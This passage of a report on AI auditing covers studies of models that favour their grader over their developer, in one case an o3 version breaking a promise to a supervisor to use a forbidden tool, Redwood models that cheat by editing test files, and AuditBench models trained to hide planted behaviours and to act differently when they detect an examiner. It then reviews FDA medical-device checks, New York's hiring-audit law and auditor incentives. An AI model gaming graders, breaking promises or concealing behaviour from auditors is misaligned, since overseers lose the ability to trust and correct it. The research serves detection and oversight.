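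The documents have to describe both preferences and make them conflict. In early tests that described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please users would have looked like one trying to please the grader. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a conflict stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised such a conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

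Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader. But they knew which party each version had been trained to please, and an auditor without that knowledge would have reached the wrong conclusion.

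The method also responded to two models trained by another organisation, Redwood Research. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing programming tests, which taught them to cheat by editing the test files. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

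| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version therefore followed the grader much more closely than the early one did, against what it had learned its developer wanted. An auditor who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model was fairly honest. The gap also widened during training on harmless coding style choices, but conflicts that didn't involve the grader produced little change.

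This is good evidence that the tendency grew in that training run, but it comes from one run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. Strictly speaking, the results also describe retrained copies of the model, not the original. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents that worked reliably, so if the method found no gap in a new model, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model was sound or the documents had failed. The coding-style tests alone took 36 retrained copies of each version of o3. An outside auditor could use this method only with a large budget and permission to retrain the model.

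### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so black-box tests can find flaws but can't rule them out. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a related technique that revealed planted behaviours without knowledge of their triggers, though nobody has yet compared it with other methods.

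Casper and colleagues also consider a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests could only collect examples of its answers. If no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's internal numbers, that would be stronger evidence that the answers didn't depend on the user's politics. But a classifier's success wouldn't prove that they did, as the OSCAR experiments showed. Casper and colleagues worry that weak audits may do harm by creating undeserved trust in a system. They reply to developers who fear leaks that auditors could work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors work on site, and under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

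In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. Because of underspecification, a model's training data, training methods and design don't determine how it will behave, so only tests of the finished model provide direct evidence about the system people will use. Black-box access is the most limited access that allows such tests. It also reveals few trade secrets and lets an auditor give the same test to models from different companies. But Cen and Alur accept that it isn't always sufficient. For example, an auditor can't use it to learn what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

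The two positions are compatible in principle, since there can be a minimum level of access even if a rigorous audit needs more. They differ on how much access auditors should normally get. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, and that audits can't be carried out on a large scale if each has to be tailored to one system's inner workings. Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will be hard to replace if they become the norm.

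AuditBench gives Cen and Alur some support. In the original tests, the three best tools were all black-box, and on the hardest targets, access to the model's internals made the agent perform slightly worse. But success also depends heavily on what "black-box" access includes. Users of a normal chat window can't write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. If a law guaranteed auditors only the access ordinary users have, the relevant success rate would be 35.5%, not 58.0%.

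The original results were disappointing for Casper and colleagues' proposal, but the newer add-ons and steering methods suggest that white-box access becomes more valuable as tools improve. AuditBench didn't test the other half of their proposal, outside-the-box access. An agent that could read the 3,000 conversations used to plant a behaviour would probably have identified it quickly without running the model. Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, uses training data in a similar way, to trace a known failure back to the examples that caused it. Finding a flaw would be harder in real training sets, which are vastly larger and don't have the relevant examples in one place.

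Cen and Alur's main argument for black-box tests, that they show how a system behaves in practice, is weaker for models that can recognise a test. They contrast AI systems with human recruiters, who can easily behave better during an audit than they normally do. That contrast no longer holds if a model behaves differently when it detects an examiner than it does with customers. An auditor then needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's visible behaviour, such as examining its internal state or training history.

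### Planted behaviours and accidental shortcuts

The success rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to real audits, because some differences between planted behaviours and accidental shortcuts raise the rate and others lower it.

Planted behaviours are easier to find than real flaws for several reasons. Somebody chose each one, so it can be described in a sentence, and an auditor's guess can match that description. A real shortcut may be a loose collection of habits that is hard to describe. Training a finished model on one narrow behaviour also tends to change a small and recognisable part of its internals, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a flaw from the main training may be spread more widely. Their agent was also told that there was something to find.

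In other ways, planted behaviours are harder to detect than accidental flaws. All 56 AuditBench models were trained not to confess to their planted behaviours, whereas nobody trains a model to conceal an accidental shortcut. An accidental flaw may also appear constantly in ordinary use. However, a model can't confess to a shortcut it can't put into words.

How a behaviour is planted also matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted shortcuts much closer to the medical examples than AuditBench's. They trained versions of a small language model to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian. They trained only the final answers, not the step-by-step reasoning. An AI agent then audited 163 of these models, starting with ten answers from cases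 where the shortcut applied.

The agent did best on race and worst on age. With black-box access, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for the answer. An auditor who relies on reading the reasoning may miss shortcuts that it doesn't mention. Results also varied with side effects of the training. Among models with the race shortcut, those that had kept more of their medical knowledge showed more evidence of the shortcut, both in their reasoning and in their internals. These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool's score depends partly on how carefully researchers made the test models.

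AuditBench also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the scoring doesn't penalise an agent for the nine wrong guesses that may accompany a right one. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, and some of the "wrong" ones might be genuine flaws that nobody had planted.

Even on generous assumptions, a clean report would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose that half of all models had a serious hidden behaviour (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real share), and that an audit found 58% of these and never raised a false alarm. Of 100 models, the 50 sound ones would pass, but so would 21 of the 50 flawed ones, so about 30% of the models with a clean report would be flawed. If the audit found only 22.2% of the flawed models, the average for AuditBench's hardest targets, that figure would be about 44%, only slightly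 below the 50% before the audit.

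## What happened to medical AI after it was cleared for use

Experiments with planted flaws can't show how often official checks miss real ones. Medicine has the longest record of such checks, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been authorising devices that use AI since 1995. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

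### Clearance by comparison

Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which is for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, by comparing their purpose, technology and test performance. The older product need not use AI. A new kind of device with no equivalent goes through a De Novo request, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024, of which 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval.

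A 510(k) clearance doesn't always require a new study of patients. Suppose the marker model's manufacturer compared it with an older X-ray program that had scored 88% on its own test. The marker model's 90% would look at least as good, even though the two programs had never been tested on the same images. The older program may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next through such comparisons. Windecker and colleagues point out that a manufacturer can even use a recalled device as its comparator.

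Developers often want to retrain a model after sale, but changing a device can require a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers agree on some changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. The FDA finalised its advice on these plans in August 2025, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. Such a plan could help a manufacturer fix a shortcut faster. But if the plan only required each new version to score 88% on the original test images, a retrained model could start using the marker instead of the lungs and still pass.

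### What the FDA recommends

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) comes much closer to describing the marker than the European AI Act does. The agency warns that models can learn features that are unique to particular scanners or clinics and have little to do with the patient's condition. Its examples include a data set in which every diseased patient's image came from the same instrument and a set of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. The agency also notes that such spurious correlations are particularly hard to identify if the test data share them.

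The draft therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Testing at three sites would catch the marker only if at least one of them used its scanners differently. If one hospital in ten did, three hospitals chosen at random would include at least one such hospital 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The company would need 29 hospitals to raise that chance to 95%.

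The FDA also recommends breaking down results by clinical site and by equipment, such as the brand of camera. This could expose the marker at the first hospital, without any outside data, but only if the company chose the right measure. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. For the marker model, they would be:

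| Images from the first hospital | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking scanner (500) | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Other scanners (500) | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| All (1,000) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A company that compared only accuracy would find no difference between the scanners, but sensitivity and specificity for each scanner would show that the model called every patient from one scanner sick and every patient from the others healthy. The draft calls for a subgroup to be large enough for firm statistical conclusions only if the manufacturer makes a claim about it, but a few dozen images would be enough to reveal a failure this complete.

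These are only recommendations, and they would remain so in a final version. The FDA listed the document as a lower priority for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

### The evidence behind cleared devices

Public records suggest that many manufacturers supplied much less than the draft recommends. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). Another 218 had no such study, according to their summaries, and the summaries for the remaining 180 didn't include this information. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 followed new patients without randomising them and 12 were randomised trials. The summaries for the other 259 didn't include the study design.

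Only 145 of the 505 clinical studies gave separate information for men and women, and only 117 gave it by age group. Some of the studies may also not have been external validations, because a retrospective study can use old images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by searching for registered trials linked to the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They found them for 34. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. These figures are probably too low, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries. Both studies also depend on public documents, and FDA reviewers may have seen tests that hospitals and patients can't see.

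Even when a manufacturer has tested its model, the test may hide a failure. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, worked with 92 experts to compile common mistakes in testing models that analyse videos of operations. They reviewed published papers and found these mistakes were widespread. In one example, a model had to outline surgical instruments in each frame. Its average score over all frames hid much worse performance in the two most important and complex phases of the operation.

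Another common mistake is to treat frames from the same operation as independent cases. In experiments on surgical videos, Reinke and colleagues found that this could understate the uncertainty of a score and change which model ranked first. A regulator that used such scores to compare a new device with an old one could draw the wrong conclusion even if neither manufacturer had concealed anything.

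### What recalls can show

In the United States, a recall means that a manufacturer removes a product or corrects it, for example with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors.

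The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for medical specialty, period of clearance and whether the manufacturer was a public company. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures. They propose requiring tests on new patients or issuing clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

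A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. Their study counted fewer recalls than the earlier one and found a weaker link.

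| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None, according to the summary | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw difference in recalls is about threefold, but it shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the summary didn't include this information. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Part of the raw difference may come from hardware, since manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of the stand-alone software.

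Ren and colleagues may also have adjusted for too much, because they included reported safety problems. If poor validation leads to problems in use, and those problems lead to recalls, adjusting for the problems removes part of validation's effect on recalls from the estimate. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they don't establish how many.

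Some of the other patterns have innocent explanations. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. But many AI devices were new, so later recalls had not had time to happen. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers think pressure from investors might explain this, but those companies may also sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

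Recalls reveal even less about shortcuts. If doctors noticed the marker model's failures, and the company investigated and recalled it, the database would probably list a diagnostic error, the same label it gives to errors that had nothing to do with a learned cue. Ren and colleagues used more detailed codes and found that the most common problems among recalled devices involved how people used the device (12 devices), its software (11) and its output (10). A usage problem can mean that a hospital used the device in a setting unlike the one where the manufacturer tested it, which would be a distribution shift, or that staff misread the instructions.

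Nobody can tell from these codes what share of recalls involved shortcuts, or how many shortcuts never led to a recall. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that the manufacturer hadn't labelled as recalls, so a company that found a shortcut and quietly retrained its model might not appear in their data. A device with no recalls may be sound, little used or badly monitored.

### Epic's sepsis model

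An outside evaluation can measure a failure that nobody has reported. The best-known case concerns a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation, and Epic, which makes patient-record software, released the model without FDA clearance. The case therefore doesn't show what the FDA's process would have missed.

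Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and measured an AUC of 0.63. Abulibdeh and colleagues recount that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients. About 66 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. At these rates, the model would have flagged about 180 of every 1,000 stays, and only about 22 of those would have involved sepsis.

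Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A different alert threshold would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. The last change suggests that the old model had a problem much like a shortcut. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can use the order to predict sepsis accurately in old records without giving anyone an early warning. Wong and colleagues' test didn't identify that cue, but it showed that the model was failing and needed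 only the model's scores and the hospital's own records to do so.

### A trial of outcomes

The strongest evidence in favour of a medical AI system comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

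To measure sensitivity, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed. They used interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers and another 82 were interval cancers, a sensitivity of 338/420, or 80.5%. In the other group, the figures were 262 and 93, or 73.8%. The AI group did not have more false alarms than the other group, and earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading work with AI. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

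The trial supports these conclusions whether or not anyone knows which cues the system uses. It assigned women to groups at random, so the groups should have differed only in the method of screening. Even if the system relied partly on irrelevant traces of the clinic or machine, the radiologists using it still found a larger share of the cancers. An auditor who later discovered such a shortcut would have reason to worry about other clinics, but not to reject the result for the clinics in the trial.

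A trial can also show that a promising system doesn't help. Reinke and colleagues describe AI programs that spot polyps during bowel examinations. The programs did well on the detection measures that manufacturers used to test them. But in a randomised trial in community clinics, they didn't improve the detection of adenomas, the growths that matter most because they can turn into cancer. They also lengthened the procedure and led to more irrelevant findings.

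The Swedish result is harder to extend to other places. The trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. If the system relied on a feature of those machines' images, a clinic with a different brand might not get the same benefit, and the trial can't rule this out because it didn't include other machines. A software update raises the same doubt, since a retrained model may rely on different cues.

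The average result also doesn't show that every group of women benefited. A subgroup with 5% of the cancers would have had about 21 of the 420 in the AI group, too few to rule out a serious drop in sensitivity for those women.

### Watching devices in use

Monitoring after sale could continue once a trial ends and cover every hospital and every new version. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. They generally don't have to submit a plan for monitoring performance to get 510(k) clearance, although the FDA can require one for some types of device and encourages other manufacturers to include one.

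Reports of harm are a weak way to find a shortcut. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in either the FDA's database of adverse events or the safety notices from 18 European countries. At the second hospital, the marker model would miss half the sick patients. Many of those patients would go home, and another clinic might make the diagnosis months later without knowing that an AI system had read the first X-ray. The FDA similarly notes in its draft that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance if the process is highly automated or if different professionals see the patient afterwards.

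Deliberate checking would work much better. Suppose the second hospital confirmed the diagnoses of 20 randomly chosen patients and raised an alarm if the model had got 14 or fewer right. The marker model, which is 50% accurate, would trigger the alarm 98% of the time, while a model that was still 90% accurate would trigger it only about 1% of the time. Detecting a smaller decline, from 90% to 85%, just as reliably would take roughly 800 confirmed diagnoses.

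US policy may come to depend more on this kind of checking. In 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, and Congress has since told it to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This would protect patients only if the monitoring could detect failures that nobody had complained about.

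Some useful monitoring doesn't require diagnoses. The marker model labels half the patients sick at both hospitals, so its totals would not look suspicious. But if the second hospital counted the results by scanner, it would find that the model labelled all the patients from one machine sick and all the others healthy. Staff who knew that the machines scanned similar patients would realise something was wrong. The hospital would normally have the necessary records already, whereas the manufacturer might have to ask for them.

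## Audit laws and auditors studied in practice

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has applied to hiring software since July 2023, long enough for researchers to study what employers and auditors do when audits are compulsory.

Under the law, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

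### The impact ratio

The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. But New York's law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

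Ratios for small groups are unreliable. The only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also have left these women out, because the rules allow it to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

A more basic problem is that the impact ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chooses the right people. Choosing applicants at random would give ratios close to 1. Suppose a tool has learned to favour CVs written in a particular template, because a recruiter who supplied many of the company's best past employees used that template. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 400 of each use the template, the tool selects those 800 people. The selection rate is 40% for both sexes, so the ratio is 1. If the template is equally common in every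 racial group, the ratios for race will also be 1. The audit would show no disparity, even though the tool was selecting people by the layout of their CVs.

The audit could catch this shortcut if the cue were spread unevenly across groups. If only 280 of the women used the template, their ratio would be 0.7, and the auditor would see a problem without knowing about the template, though someone would still have to find the cause.

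For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may use the scores very differently. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 80 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate the ratios from a table of past applicants without running the tool, and so needs even less than black-box access.

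### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The search and follow-up emails to the employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

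These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

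The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. That may be because employers don't publish bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools violated the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers couldn't establish why.

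For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find that were published up to early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier finding than it seems to, because one audit can report 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they fell at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

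The quality of the audits was a bigger concern. The law lets auditors use test data if there are too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result, and 16% of the reports used it. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores, which usually produces good ratios but provides no information about the tool. Others used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

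In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and also assesses 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%), depending on how many of them were selected, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Putting all the unrecorded applicants in one group is an extreme assumption, and the figure dropped to 28% when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

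### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public agencies, published an audit that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the audit, reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. When they phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

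Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. An inspector could correct all of these problems without learning that a tool was choosing people by CV template.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Complaints are a weak basis for finding shortcuts, because a rejected candidate sees only the rejection and can't compare it with other people's results.

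Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and an early focus on decisions made by algorithms. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic decision tools affect employees. Neither change adds a test of whether a tool selects suitable people.

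National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Illinois employers have been liable since January 2026 if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect, whereas New York's law requires employers only to report the ratios. Illinois also forbids employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group such as race. Laws rarely name a specific cue as this one does, but the ban helps only with that cue.

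### Paying auditors to tell the truth

New York's rules exclude auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems may lose the next contract. Companies in Europe generally choose and pay their notified bodies too.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had hired their own environmental auditors since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and the state regulator. Half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

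1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the work.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so probably many auditors skipped some of the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), most of them just below it. When engineers measured the same plants, 59% were above the limit.

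| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But the auditors' readings rose sharply when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own.

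The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or by 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator punished those plants most severely. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI. An auditor who will lose a client over a bad impact ratio has much the same reason to make the results look better as an auditor measuring a client's pollution. A regulator could assign AI auditors at random, pay them from a fund that companies contribute to, and have someone else recalculate a sample of their results. Such recalculations would quickly have exposed the New York audits that were based on random scores.

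But the auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure and where, and their main failing was dishonesty, whereas an honest AI auditor can still miss a shortcut. If an auditor reported that the X-ray model was 90% accurate at the first hospital, a second auditor who repeated the test would get the same result, and both would earn the bonus for accuracy. Paying auditors to agree with one another could even discourage unusual tests.

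Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme that would suit AI better, in which whoever commissions the audit secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A regulator could occasionally send auditors a model with a planted shortcut, without telling them which model it was, and pay them for finding it. This would reward skill as well as honesty, at least for the kinds of flaw the regulator thought to plant.

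### Certificates that attract the wrong companies

When certification is voluntary, the companies that seek it may be the ones with the most to hide. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on about half a million popular websites, some of which had paid for a privacy seal from TRUSTe. He judged the sites using automated tests for spam, spyware and scams by SiteAdvisor, a security firm he advised.

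| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal was more common on untrustworthy sites (0.38%) than on trustworthy ones (0.17%). The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

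TRUSTe relied largely on what sites said about themselves. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since 2003 had led it to require a change. BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and the sites it certified did slightly better than average, though the difference could be due to chance. But it had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed the scheme to new members.

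TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, since a site can improve during certification and still be worse than the average site that never applied. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered things that TRUSTe's rules didn't, such as how many emails a site sent, though visitors might not have known the rules left these out.

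Edelman's study is a reason for caution about voluntary AI certificates, though it doesn't show that certified AI companies are worse than others. Many corporate buyers will demand a certificate from every supplier, which would bring in good companies as well as bad ones. Compulsory audits should avoid the problem because nobody can opt out. New York's law only partly avoids it, since employers can decide that the law doesn't cover them or withhold a bad result. This selection would make published audits look better than the tools in use, whereas Edelman found that the seal attracted worse sites.

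### Testing whole systems

A tool's effects also depend on the people and software around it. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model, for example at how doctors use its recommendations or at whether errors arise when data pass between programs. Such an audit could help with the scanner marker, since an auditor watching staff at both hospitals might notice that they assigned patients to scanners differently.

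Such audits are still at an early stage. Davis and colleagues found that 65.5% of the documents they reviewed proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did usually didn't say what qualifications the auditor needed or whether they worked for the company. Many also treated a model's accuracy as if it measured the whole system's performance. The review's database search ended in November 2024, so practice may have improved since.

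The audits that people did carry out show why access matters. When auditors examined AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, some of the models and training data had come from outside partners, which limited what the company and its auditors could check. Auditors of hiring software have the same difficulty because, as Wright and colleagues note, most employers rent their tools, and neither the employers nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data. Without it, an auditor would struggle to discover, for example, that past hires shared a CV template.

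Singapore tried a more practical approach in 2025 with its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. Pilots like this can show which tests are affordable and what testers need from a company, but they can't show how much the testers miss unless flaws are planted in the systems beforehand.

### Whether a weak audit is better than none

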